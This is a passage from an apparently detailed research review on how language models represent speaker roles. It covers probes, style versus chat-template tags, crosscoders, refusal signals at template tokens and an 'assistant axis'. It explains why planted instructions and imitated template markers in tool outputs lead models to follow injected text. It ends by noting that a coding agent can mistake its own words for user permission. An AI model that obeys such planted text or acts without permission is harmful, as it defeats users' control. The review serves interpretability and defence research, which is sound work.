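Inside tool tags, the user score fell by only 3 to 12 points. If the scores followed the tags, the user score would be near zero and the tool score near 100%. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern from the early layers onward, and the tags didn't regain influence in the later ones.

The tags still had some effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the tool score of user text rose from 0.0% to 9.3%. These figures are averages over many tokens, so the tags may have shifted every token slightly or changed about a tenth of them completely.

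The test also allows another interpretation. Because the whole conversation was inside one tool message, the model could in principle represent both that a tool supplied the text and that a user is speaking at this point in it, much as someone reading a play knows both that it is a play and which character is speaking. The probe can't show both, because the percentages it assigns to the roles must add up to 100%.

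However, the model followed instructions in planted text more often when the text scored higher for a role with authority. So if models represent the speaker and the source separately, the source doesn't reliably determine which instructions they follow.

### What counts as style

Ye and colleagues also measured which features of the writing raise the reasoning score. They took passages in user messages that imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and had another model change one feature at a time while keeping the argument the same.

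| Change to the passage | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% |
| The five most typical phrases replaced | 60% |
| Clipped sentences turned into ordinary prose | 42% |
| All features of the style removed | 20% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but a single two-word phrase accounted for 14 points. An even smaller cue was the space before "The". The tokenizer has separate tokens for "The" with and without a preceding space, and only the one without a space strongly raised the reasoning score. This cue comes from the template, even though it occurs in the message text, because the gpt-oss format starts the text right after a marker, with no space before the first word.

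Stating the source of a passage also affected its scores. The team placed the same passage in 212 framings, some of which named a source in words or imitated the format of another model. About 24% of the framings presented the passage as coming from the user, and these made up the entire top 5% by user score. Because the passage never changed, its own style can't explain the difference. The probe therefore responds to anything in the text that suggests a speaker, not just style.

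In user messages that imitated reasoning, the reasoning score started low and rose as the passage went on. The user tag may set the starting point and then lose influence as evidence from the text builds up. A style may also just take several words to become recognizable.

### The system role and position

Position affects system text much as style affects text in other roles. Wang and colleagues had found that models they trained to separate roles prioritized whatever came first. Ye and colleagues looked for signs of this tendency in gpt-oss-20b, which its developers had already trained to rank roles.

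In one experiment, researchers removed all tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. Untagged text at the start had a system score near 100%, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Even when the system message came first, its score dropped quickly from token to token.

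The probe's training data had the same positions under every tag, so the probe can't have learned this pattern from the data. But the test placed the system tag after a hundred tokens of untagged text. A system message normally comes first in the gpt-oss format, so the model has had little reason to learn what one looks like that late. The result shows that a system tag in an unusual place isn't enough to produce a high system score, but the tag may still have an effect in its usual place.

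The scores also help predict what the model will do, though they leave much of its behavior unexplained. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, and used the ratio of system score to user score to predict whether the model would follow the user. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio reached 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.52 for a control with shuffled labels.

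### One shared feature or two that overlap

These measurements do not fully support the claim that style and tags produce the same internal feature. A footnote in the paper softens the claim to say that the two are the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. A reasoning tag adds (2, 0) to it, and a reasoning style adds (3, 4). A probe trained on tags alone learns to use only the first number, because the second doesn't change with the tag. It outputs 2 for the tag and 3 for the style, so the style appears to be a stronger version of the same signal. But a later layer could easily tell them apart by the second number, which is 0 for the tag and 4 for the style. The cosine similarity of the two directions is only 0.6.

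Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for security weaknesses, examined this in a replication on gpt-oss-20b, published on the forum LessWrong. The main effects appeared again, but their strength at a given layer differed from the original study. Reasoning-style text scored about 87% at layer 8 but about 67% at layer 12, the layer the original study used. Mogford then compared the activations on reasoning-style passages with those on plain rewordings of the same content. About 95% of the difference lay outside the directions the role probe uses.

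This rules out the idea that the style is only the effect of the tag. But the remaining 5%, which lies within the probe's directions, is more than chance would predict. The probe uses only four independent directions out of thousands, and these would contain well under 1% of a randomly oriented difference. Much of the difference would lie outside them in any case, because rewording a passage also changes many things unrelated to role. The evidence fits a partial overlap between style and tag better than either a single feature or two unrelated ones.

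Training results also suggest that content and structure affect the model's answer through partly separate mechanisms. Edelman and colleagues tuned Qwen3.5-27B to identify the source of a passage despite misleading content. The model learned to do this, but text that imitated chat-template markers still misled it, apart from small gains on a few formats. Training on imitated markers didn't help at all with misleading content. If the model had a single judgement of role that training could make more accurate, training on one kind of misleading cue should have helped more with the other.

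*Who is In Charge?* (2025) used probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a response would obey. The direction for conflicts between system and user was distinct from the directions for three kinds of social authority described in words. This suggests that tags and descriptions of authority don't all produce the same internal signal. The result bears only indirectly on role, because the probes predicted a decision rather than the speaker.

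### Changing the activations along a role direction

If the model uses the information that a role probe detects, changing that information inside the model should change its behaviour. Ye and colleagues didn't report such an intervention. Their evidence comes from changing the text, which also changes things other than the perceived role.

Mogford tried two interventions, using 16 requests with a passage in either reasoning style or plain style. The first was steering along the probe's reasoning direction, which changed the reasoning score as intended but hardly changed whether the model complied. Mogford then steered along a direction computed from the difference between runs that had ended in compliance and runs that had ended in refusal, and this also had little effect. The method was evidently too weak to change the decision, so the first result is little evidence that the reasoning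 direction plays no part in it. Mogford had initially drawn that conclusion and withdrew it.

The second intervention, activation patching, replaced a reasoning-style passage's activations with those from its plain version. This cut the rate of compliance from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size cut it just as much, and an enlarged change along the role directions did no better than an equally large change along random ones. The drop in compliance therefore can't be attributed to role.

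Mogford also found that the reasoning score no longer predicted the outcome among passages of the same style. Style may affect the score and the behaviour separately. The scores could also vary too little within a style to predict anything, and 16 requests are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

In a reply, Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, agreed that the probe directions are measurements downstream of the model's role feature, not the direction that causes the behaviour. The paper's team had first got good steering results but then found that they weren't robust. Ye uses an argument borrowed from economics to defend a different causal claim, that confusion about roles makes models follow the wrong instructions. The experiment keeps the text fixed and varies only its stated source. Compliance comes after the measurement, so it can't have caused the score. Any hidden third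 factor would have to change with the real tags, respond to a stated source and affect compliance, and Ye argues that such a factor would be the role or a part of it.

The argument holds only if the stated source affects the model's behaviour solely through its representation of who is speaking. But a phrase that names the user may also make the next sentence look like a request, and the model might respond to that without representing the speaker at all. Ye accepts that the experiments on style are harder to defend than those with fixed text, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

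### Information that is readable before it has an effect

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran interventions on a related distinction. Their prompts put the same sentence, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76.", after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note". Both versions are user messages with the same tag, so "role" here means whether the sentence is an instruction or material to work on.

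The team trained probes on 1,440 prompts per model and varied quotation marks separately from role. The strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role that the probes had seen in training, and they still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only surface features such as length, position and punctuation reached 0.508. Information about role is also present before instruction tuning. In a separate test on 120 examples, probes scored 0.912 on the base Qwen model and 0.972 on the tuned one.

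To see where this information could affect behaviour, they computed the average difference $d$ between activations on instructions and on data, scaled to length 1. They then ran the model on two requests, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator, and copied only the part along $d$ from one run into the other:

$$h' = h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h^{D} - h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the run they changed, and $h^{D}$ is the activation in the run they copied from. Copying the part along $d$ never changed the choice of tool in layers 8 to 16. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of the choices, while copying everything except that part changed only 4% to 7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model's activations show the role in earlier layers than those where changing it affects the choice.

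It is less clear from the experiment what the direction represents. Both requests were real instructions from the user, so there was no difference in role to copy. If copying along $d$ switched the tool from calculator to weather, then in those later layers the direction must carry information about the chosen action as well as role. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along a direction and does not vary role alone.

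Results on longer tasks support this caution. When Qwen worked with simulated workplace messages, it followed planted instructions in 34.6% of cases. Adjusting its activations along the role direction left the rate about the same. Adjusting them along a direction computed from earlier successes and failures on the same kind of task lowered the rate to 21.2%, but nothing in how that direction was computed ties it to role.

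Balp-Straffon and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, which usually follows the user when the system message disagrees. Linear probes could predict from the model's activations which of the two it would follow. The team fitted a direction to each conflict separately and steered along the average of these directions, which raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. Directions chosen mainly because they separated the outcomes well across all conflicts did not give comparable control. The steering covered only four conflicts on one model, but it shows that the best direction for reading a piece of information may be a poor one for changing it. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

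### Behaviour that follows the tag

*Position, Role or Label?* gave models a single instruction with nothing to contradict it. They carried it out more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it. The gap ranged from under 0.1 to 25.4 percentage points, and it was clearly above zero in 23 of the 26 combinations of model and mode. These results suggest that tags are not always "nearly invisible" to models' perception of roles, as Ye and colleagues describe them, because moving a sentence from one role to another would then make no difference to behaviour.

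When a user's line conflicted with a tool's, the two gpt-oss models favored the user's line 69% to 77% of the time, averaged over both orders. For one of the models, the advantage did not hold in each order separately. Ye and colleagues also studied the gpt-oss family most closely. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured a positive effect of the system role on gpt-oss-20b, which is consistent with the user's overall advantage over the tool.

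These findings are consistent with the probe results if models combine several cues. A short, neutral instruction contains little evidence of who wrote it, so the tag can have a visible effect. In the tomato conversation, hundreds of words in a distinctive style pointed to a different speaker than the tag did. A model that adds up such evidence would follow the tag for the short instruction and the style in the tomato conversation.

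Models also differ in how much they rely on each kind of cue. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a passage came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the content was misleading, but it failed when random web text included imitated markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitated markers. The results from Ye and colleagues' four open models therefore don't show how much models in general rely on style, although no model in Edelman and colleagues' later study was reliable against both kinds of cue.

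### How training can favour content over tags

A model can find any token's role exactly by looking back to the most recent special token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer network can do this.

They trained such a network on artificial conversations to see whether it would learn the rule. User, assistant and tool messages each had a different token distribution, as a simple form of style. In the first stage of training, 90% of the conversations had no markers, to imitate pretraining. In the second, every message had special tokens and a role name, and the loss was computed only on the assistant's messages.

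After this second stage, the network predicted normal conversations almost perfectly, but it attended almost entirely to nearby content rather than the role names. Training didn't change this because content still identified the speaker every time. When Edelman and colleagues added training examples in which a tool message had the content of a user message, the network's attention moved to the role names. But the network still didn't distinguish real special tokens from ordinary tokens that had served the same purpose in the first stage.

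The experiment is tiny and its pretraining stage is artificial, but it offers a plausible explanation for the probe results. Content helps the model identify speakers from the start of pretraining, while special tokens are introduced late and add no information as long as they indicate the same speaker as the content. Wang and colleagues' tuned models relied on the type of task for a similar reason.

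### Probes trained on other text

A probe's direction depends on the training examples its developers choose, so it is risky to treat one probe as the measure of role. Whereas Ye and colleagues had used single messages, Edelman and colleagues trained their probe on conversations with several messages. They filled these messages with random tokens, which had no style or meaning, and the probe had to predict only whether each token was in a tool output.

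They then tested whether the probes could detect tool outputs that the model had mistaken for user messages. For comparison, they trained over 100 versions of a probe based on the method of Ye and colleagues and kept the best one. Their own probe detected more of these cases at the same false alarm rates, from 0 to 1%. A likely reason is that a probe trained on conversations with several messages has to learn which of several role tags currently applies, while a probe trained on single messages can rely on any trace of the only tag present.

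The comparison shows that the earlier probes gave an incomplete reading of role. But a probe trained only on random tokens also responded to misleading text in tool outputs, which supports the earlier view that a model's internal record of roles can differ from the true tags.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording around a text can affect a probe direction. The study examined whether models notice that they are being tested, using a method close to that of the role probes, in which identical text is placed inside different wrappers. Noël wrote six wrappers that present a text as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, for 36 pairs. Two directions from the same pair of wrappers, computed on different texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37.

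Role probes involve fewer such choices, since a model's template fixes the tags. But a direction learned from ChatML's user tag may still partly represent the word "user", the line break after it or the start of a message. Testing the probe on new passages under the same tag wouldn't reveal this, even if its accuracy were high. One way to check would be to replace the role names with arbitrary words and retrain the model briefly, but none of these studies did so.

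### Reuse on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

Gupta and Tembey applied the method to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026). They trained role probes on 630 web documents and checked them on 70 more, again keeping the text the same while changing the tag. They used layer 20 of Qwen and layer 16 of Gemma.

Their test prompts placed a trusted task and some outside content in a single user message. For each model, 2,000 prompts had an instruction planted in the outside content, and 1,000 harmless ones didn't. They averaged the system scores of up to 16 tokens from each prompt's outside content. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

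| Prompts compared with harmless ones | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All with planted instructions | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Those where the model followed the instruction | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Those where it didn't | 0.631 | 0.757 |

On both models, the system score separated the cases better when the model had followed the planted instruction, although the gap for Gemma was under five points. This result agrees with the earlier link between role scores and behaviour. It is not a direct replication, because Ye and colleagues used the user and reasoning scores for planted text, while Gupta and Tembey used the system score.

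All of these figures come from matched templates, meaning the harmless prompts had the same system message, headings and layout as the others. Without matching, a probe could separate the two groups by their format. Gupta and Tembey had older system scores from before they matched the templates, but they report only the new ones. They no longer had the exact settings of the older probe, and they warn that a comparison would mix the effect of matching with the effect of changing the probe. The effect of matching on the scores is therefore unknown.

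Even with matched layouts, differences in wording, length or source may account for part of the results, as Gupta and Tembey note. Length matters particularly because, in gpt-oss-20b, the system score was lower for tokens later in the prompt. If the same is true in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, a short piece of outside content would score higher than a long one simply because its tokens come earlier.

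## Base and tuned models compared from inside, and interventions at template tokens

Most of the probing results come from tuned models alone, so they can't show how much of what a probe detects came from post-training. To find out, researchers can run a tuned model and its base version on the same string and compare their activations token by token. If only the tuned model represents something, post-training may have added it, and activation patching can test whether it affects the output.

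### One dictionary for two models

An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and each one rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers infer its meaning from the kinds of text that activate it.

A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models together. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, used the method to compare the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B at one middle layer. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ on a given token, which the crosscoder computes from both models' activations. It also has two directions, one per model. Adding up the active features gives a reconstruction of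 each model's activation:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{tuned}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}$$

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and the constants $b$ are zero. A user asks for a joke and also says something false. The joke feature has strength 2 and direction (1, 0) in both models. The false-claim feature has strength 1, with direction (0, 3) in the tuned model and (0, 0) in the base model. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs the base model's activation as (2, 0) and the tuned model's as (2, 3). Because the crosscoder is trained to reproduce both activations, a direction of length zero suggests that the base model doesn't represent the concept.

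To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

The joke feature has the same length in both models and scores 0.5, while the false-claim feature scores 1. A feature with length 1 in the base model and 2 in the tuned one would score 0.75. Minder and colleagues classify features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those that score at least 0.9 as tuned-only.

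### Why early crosscoders found too many new features

The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features of Gemma 2 2B as tuned-only, but many of them had no clear meaning. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, which adds a penalty to the reconstruction error so that few features are active at once:

$$\text{penalty} = \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

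The penalty can cause the crosscoder to set a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept matters a lot in the tuned model and a little in the base model. If including the base model's direction would reduce the error by 0.01 but raise the penalty by 0.02, the crosscoder gets a lower total loss by leaving it out. The feature then looks new in the tuned model, although the base model has it too.

The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting one shared concept in two. With strength 1, directions of length 1 and $\mu$ set to 1, a shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a tuned-only feature that are active together add the same amount. The crosscoder can therefore learn the pair instead, and the tuned-only feature then looks like something that tuning introduced.

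To detect both errors, the team took each feature's direction in the tuned model and calculated how much of it was needed to explain each model's activations. The base amount divided by the tuned amount is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it. The table counts a tuned-only label as false if this ratio is above 0.6. The team then trained a different kind of crosscoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per token on average and doesn't penalize length. A split concept takes up two of the limited places and a shared concept only one, which discourages splitting.

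| Model | Original: labelled tuned-only | Original: false | Revised: labelled tuned-only | Revised: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had trained a smaller crosscoder on the same models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Minder and colleagues found similar patterns in its features, so the fault doesn't come from one team's training run.

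The revised count of 134 is tiny compared with the dictionary's 73,728 features, but it isn't a count of everything tuning added. In the same crosscoder, 301 features have a value below 0.2 on the ratio test. The method also favours shared features, so a tuned-only feature has to be unusually useful to be included in the dictionary. For example, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it takes priority over a tuned-only feature that reduces the total by 1.0.

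### Features that fire on template tokens

Of Gemma's 134 tuned-only features, 40% are active mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activity there. A Gemma conversation with one request has about nine template tokens before the answer (four before the user's text and five after it), and most conversations have far more ordinary tokens than that. Kissane and colleagues had already suspected that features specific to tuned models might fire more often on template tokens.

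Many of the tuned-only features describe the user's request. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences, as in "When were you scared?" Others respond to requests for a joke, a summary or a rewrite, to the length the user wants, or to missing information. Some are quite specific. A feature for harmful instructions reached a strength of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a remark expressing dislike of French people, while a feature for stereotypes reached 47.9 on the remark and 0 on the question.

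These features are useful for choosing what kind of answer to write. The 40% figure shows where a model represents some of what it learned in tuning. It doesn't measure how much tuning adds to the representation of roles, because none of the examples is a feature for "the user is speaking" or "a turn ends here".

The figure may also be too high as an estimate for everything tuning adds. Template tokens occur in every conversation, so a feature active on them can reduce the error often. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post by the same team, warns that crosscoders tend to find such frequent patterns and may miss subtler ones.

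### Patching only the template tokens

A feature can be active on a token without affecting the answer. To test whether activations at template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, then fed its activations into the tuned model's remaining layers to predict the next token. In the version with template patching, they used the tuned model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else.

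They measured how far the hybrid's predictions were from the tuned model's, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_w p_{\text{hybrid}}(w)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{hybrid}}(w)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the hybrid gives every token the same probability as the tuned model does. For example, suppose only two next tokens are possible. If the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the hybrid gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.51.

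The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the tuned model. It excluded the first token of each answer, which the model predicts from the last template token. The hybrid has the tuned model's activation at that position, so the divergence would be almost zero and would make the method look more effective than it is. With template patching, the average divergence was 0.507 over the next nine tokens and 0.239 over full responses.

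These numbers should be compared with the divergence without any patching, which can be estimated from the team's other results. When the team added the 1,588 features most specific to the tuned model at every token, the divergence over the nine early tokens fell by 50%. Template patching reduced it by as much or slightly more, so the unpatched divergence over those tokens must have been about 1.0. The team also reports that the two models differ more than three times as much on the early tokens as over full responses, so the unpatched divergence over full responses was about 0.34 or less.

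| Activations the tuned model's upper layers receive | Nine early tokens | Full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's at every token (estimated) | about 1.0 | about 0.34 or less |
| Tuned model's at template tokens only | 0.507 | 0.239 |
| Share of the gap closed (estimated) | about half | about 30% or less |

About nine tokens before the answer therefore account for roughly half of the difference at the start of the answer. This is a large effect for so few tokens, and it fits the idea that the model uses them to determine what kind of answer to give. Their share is smaller over full responses, so most of the remaining difference is in the user's words or in the answer itself. Minder and colleagues also say that template tokens are not the full explanation.

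Part of the effect could arise because the template tokens were unfamiliar to the base model. Patching would then compensate for the unfamiliar input as well as supply what the tuned model had learned. The team had a related problem when repeating the crosscoder analysis on Llama, because some of its template tokens had very different input vectors from Gemma's. They replaced those tokens with ordinary symbols, such as a row of hash signs. Repeating the patching test with a plain-text transcript as the base model's input would help separate the two causes.

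The hybrid also contains the tuned model's upper layers in every condition, so the measured gap comes only from the lower layers. Closing half of that gap doesn't reproduce half of tuning's effect on the whole model.

### New features or old ones in new places

Even when a feature is correctly labeled tuned-only, post-training may have either created it or made an existing feature active on different text. Minder and colleagues write that a crosscoder can't distinguish these cases because each feature has a single activation strength for both models.

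They found signs that the second case occurs. In the original crosscoder, 109 tuned-only features had a near twin among the base-only features, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the twins were active mostly on different text, and some were almost never strongly active together. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. The original crosscoder tends to split shared concepts into two features, but splitting alone would produce twins that are active together.

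This matters for the features on template tokens, because a base model can presumably recognize a request for a joke from the request itself. Tuning might only have taught the model to make this information available at the end of the user's message, where the answer begins. The same uncertainty affects the response-tuning results, which suggest that much of the ability to match answers to questions exists before tuning.

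Even with all its features in use, the crosscoder closed only 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the tuned model's activations that it failed to reconstruct was about as informative as the part it reconstructed. The follow-up post reports better results from a simpler dictionary, trained only on the tuned activation minus the base activation at each token. Shared features no longer competed for places in the dictionary, and its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap.

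All the patching results come from one layer of one model with about 2 billion weights. The crosscoder comparisons on Llama suggest that the revised method works on other models, but they don't show that half of the early difference would also be at Llama's template tokens.

### How the template region can hold a summary

The template tokens come after the user's whole message, so they can build up a summary of the request over several layers. In one layer, the end-of-turn token might collect information from the request. In the next, the assistant's role tag can collect information from both the request and the end-of-turn token. By the upper layers, the last template token can get a summary from nearby template tokens without attending to the user's words again.

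Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested whether models do this when they decide whether to refuse. They used tuned versions of Gemma 2 (two sizes), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens, so that prompt length couldn't explain a difference.

They began with attention from the last template token. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. For each head, the team added up the weights on a region $R$, either the request or the template region, and averaged the sum over all requests of one kind. The attention shift is the difference between harmful and harmless requests:

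$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

For example, a head might put 30% of its attention on the template region for harmless requests and 55% for harmful ones, a shift of +0.25. In all the models, large shifts toward the template region were more common than large shifts away from it, and the request region showed the opposite pattern. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B gave most weight to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the role tag when the request was harmful.

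High attention to a token doesn't prove that the model uses the information at that token. Some heads may attend to a token that contributes almost nothing as a way of having almost no effect. The team therefore ran a patching experiment as well.

### Patching the request or the template region

When one token attends to another, it receives a vector called a value, which the attention head computes from the other token's activation. Leong and colleagues ran a model on a harmful request, such as how to make a bomb, and replaced some of these values with ones from a harmless request, such as how to read a book. They replaced the values from either the request's tokens or the template region, but never those from the last template token, because they took their measurement there.

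They measured the decision with a linear probe on the last token's final activation, to avoid generating and judging thousands of answers. The probe uses the difference between the average activations on harmless and harmful requests, and it distinguished the two kinds with an average accuracy of 98.7%. The effect of a patch is the change in the probe's score divided by the difference between the two requests' scores. For example, if the harmful request scores −4 and the harmless one scores +6, a patch that raises the score from −4 to +3 has an effect of 0.7.

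The team ranked the heads by importance and patched more and more of them. Patching the template region had a large effect after only a few heads. Patching the request had little effect with that few heads, and in most of the models its effect stayed much smaller than the template region's no matter how many heads the team patched.

The words of the request still matter. In this design the template tokens keep the information they have already collected, so patching the request removes only what the last token gets from it directly. The result shows that the last token gets most of its information about harm from the other template tokens. Those tokens must have got it from the request, because their text never changes.

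This test is much more precise than the whole-model patching on Gemma about what is moved between runs. Both runs use a tuned model with an intact template, so damaged activations can't explain the result. But the test covers only the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and it predicts the model's decision from a probe instead of observing the answer.

Both studies examine Gemma 2 2B, but only Minder and colleagues compared it with its base version. Many of the features they found only in the tuned model identify kinds of requests and are active at template tokens. Together with Leong and colleagues' results, this suggests that post-training teaches a model to gather some information about the request in the template region, or at least to gather it there more clearly.

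Both results are possible even if the model doesn't represent the assistant tag as the name of a speaker. Information may collect in this region just because the region always comes right before the answer and always has the same text. Tuning a model with the same number of meaningless tokens in that position would show whether the summary depends on the tag's meaning or only on having a fixed place. The experiment with the letters A and B as role names suggests that such a model would still learn to answer.

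### The colon before the answer

The token before the answer may contain information about the coming response as well as the request. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. To find the matching patterns in the model's activations, the company compiled a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories for them.

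The prompts introduced the model's reply with "Assistant:". According to *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, an essay on the study, the model's representations at the colon in this label indicated the emotional stance of the coming response better than those at the user's last token. The representations were also local, tracking the emotion relevant at that point in the text rather than keeping a running record of anyone's mood.

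Plausibly, the last word of the user's message still mainly reflects the user, while the colon reflects the reply. At the user's last token, the model doesn't yet have the label that marks who speaks next. An assistant is more likely to answer a distressed user calmly than with distress.

The comparison alone can't show that the change comes from the label's meaning. The colon is closer to the answer, and the model predicts the answer's first word from it, so information about the answer has to be present at the colon by the last layer. A stronger test would put a different speaker's name before the colon and check whether the emotion changes with the name.

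### A direction for the assistant's character

An assistant turn marks who speaks next, but the model also has to represent what that speaker is like. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, using five system prompts per character. This gave 1,200 answers for each character. The models also gave 1,200 answers as themselves.

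The team used another model to remove answers that didn't play the character, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of the remaining answers. The assistant axis is the average for the model's ordinary answers minus the average over the characters it fully played:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar h_c$$

Here $C$ is the number of characters. The assistant axis separates the default assistant from the other characters by construction. It also matches the main way the characters differ from each other, which is more informative. Lu and colleagues found the direction of greatest variation among the character averages without using the default answers. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. The order of the characters was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, and the default assistant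 was almost at the consultants' end. At the middle layer, the direction of greatest variation had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the assistant axis.

Steering along the axis changes how a tuned model describes itself. When a system prompt told Qwen3 32B that it was a debugger and the user asked for its name, it answered "Qwen". When the team steered it away from the assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering Llama and Gemma further in this direction produced mystical or theatrical prose.

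A model's position on the axis also changes while the role tag stays the same. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about code and writing, but moved away from it in conversations with a distressed user and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position.

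The axis measures something different from the role probes because it compares answers that all have the assistant's tag. A model can correctly continue as the assistant and still write like someone other than its usual assistant.

### How much of the axis comes from pretraining

Google released both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, so the team could repeat the analysis on the base model. They ran the tuned model's answers through the base model and averaged its activations for each character. The main directions of variation were nearly identical to those in the tuned model.

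Lu and colleagues infer that these directions probably come from pretraining. The test supports this for how the model represents characters in text. It provides less evidence about what the base model would do on its own, because the model only read the answers. A consultant's answer and a ghost's answer differ in vocabulary and subject, so any capable model would represent them differently.

In a further experiment, the team took the assistant axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they generated text. Base models aren't trained to take turns, so the prompts were sentence openings, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Each model wrote 400 continuations for each opening at each steering strength.

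Steering toward the assistant end produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. Speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose became much less common in both models. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

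A direction computed only from tuned models thus has a sensible effect on base models too. This is stronger evidence than the similarity of the averages, because the direction changed what the base models wrote. The characters it brought out were helpful people, though, not AI systems. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant's character builds mainly on such people and that post-training adds other associations, including being an AI.

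An informal experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests the same thing. The team replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the tuned model's layers, a few at a time. With only a few layers replaced, the model answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" when asked who had trained it. With half replaced, it began to follow instructions but kept the base model's direct manner.

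The team thinks the tuned layers represent the speaker as a chatbot, and the base layers then supply the chatbot most familiar from pretraining text. The model correctly gave its name as Gemma and its maker as Google only when the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. The post gives no count of answers, and mixing layers from two models may itself cause errors. But random damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific wrong answer, and the answer suggests that a model can represent itself as an AI assistant before it represents which one it is.

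## Role and turn errors in deployed systems

Role errors matter more when a model can act on them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's machine, often after asking for permission. If the model mistakes its own words for the user's answer, it can go ahead without the user's permission.

People who report such errors usually see only a symptom, such as a message that nobody typed, and not the token string behind it. The message may come from the model or from the harness, the software that assembles the string, runs the tools and displays the output. At least four faults would look the same on the screen.

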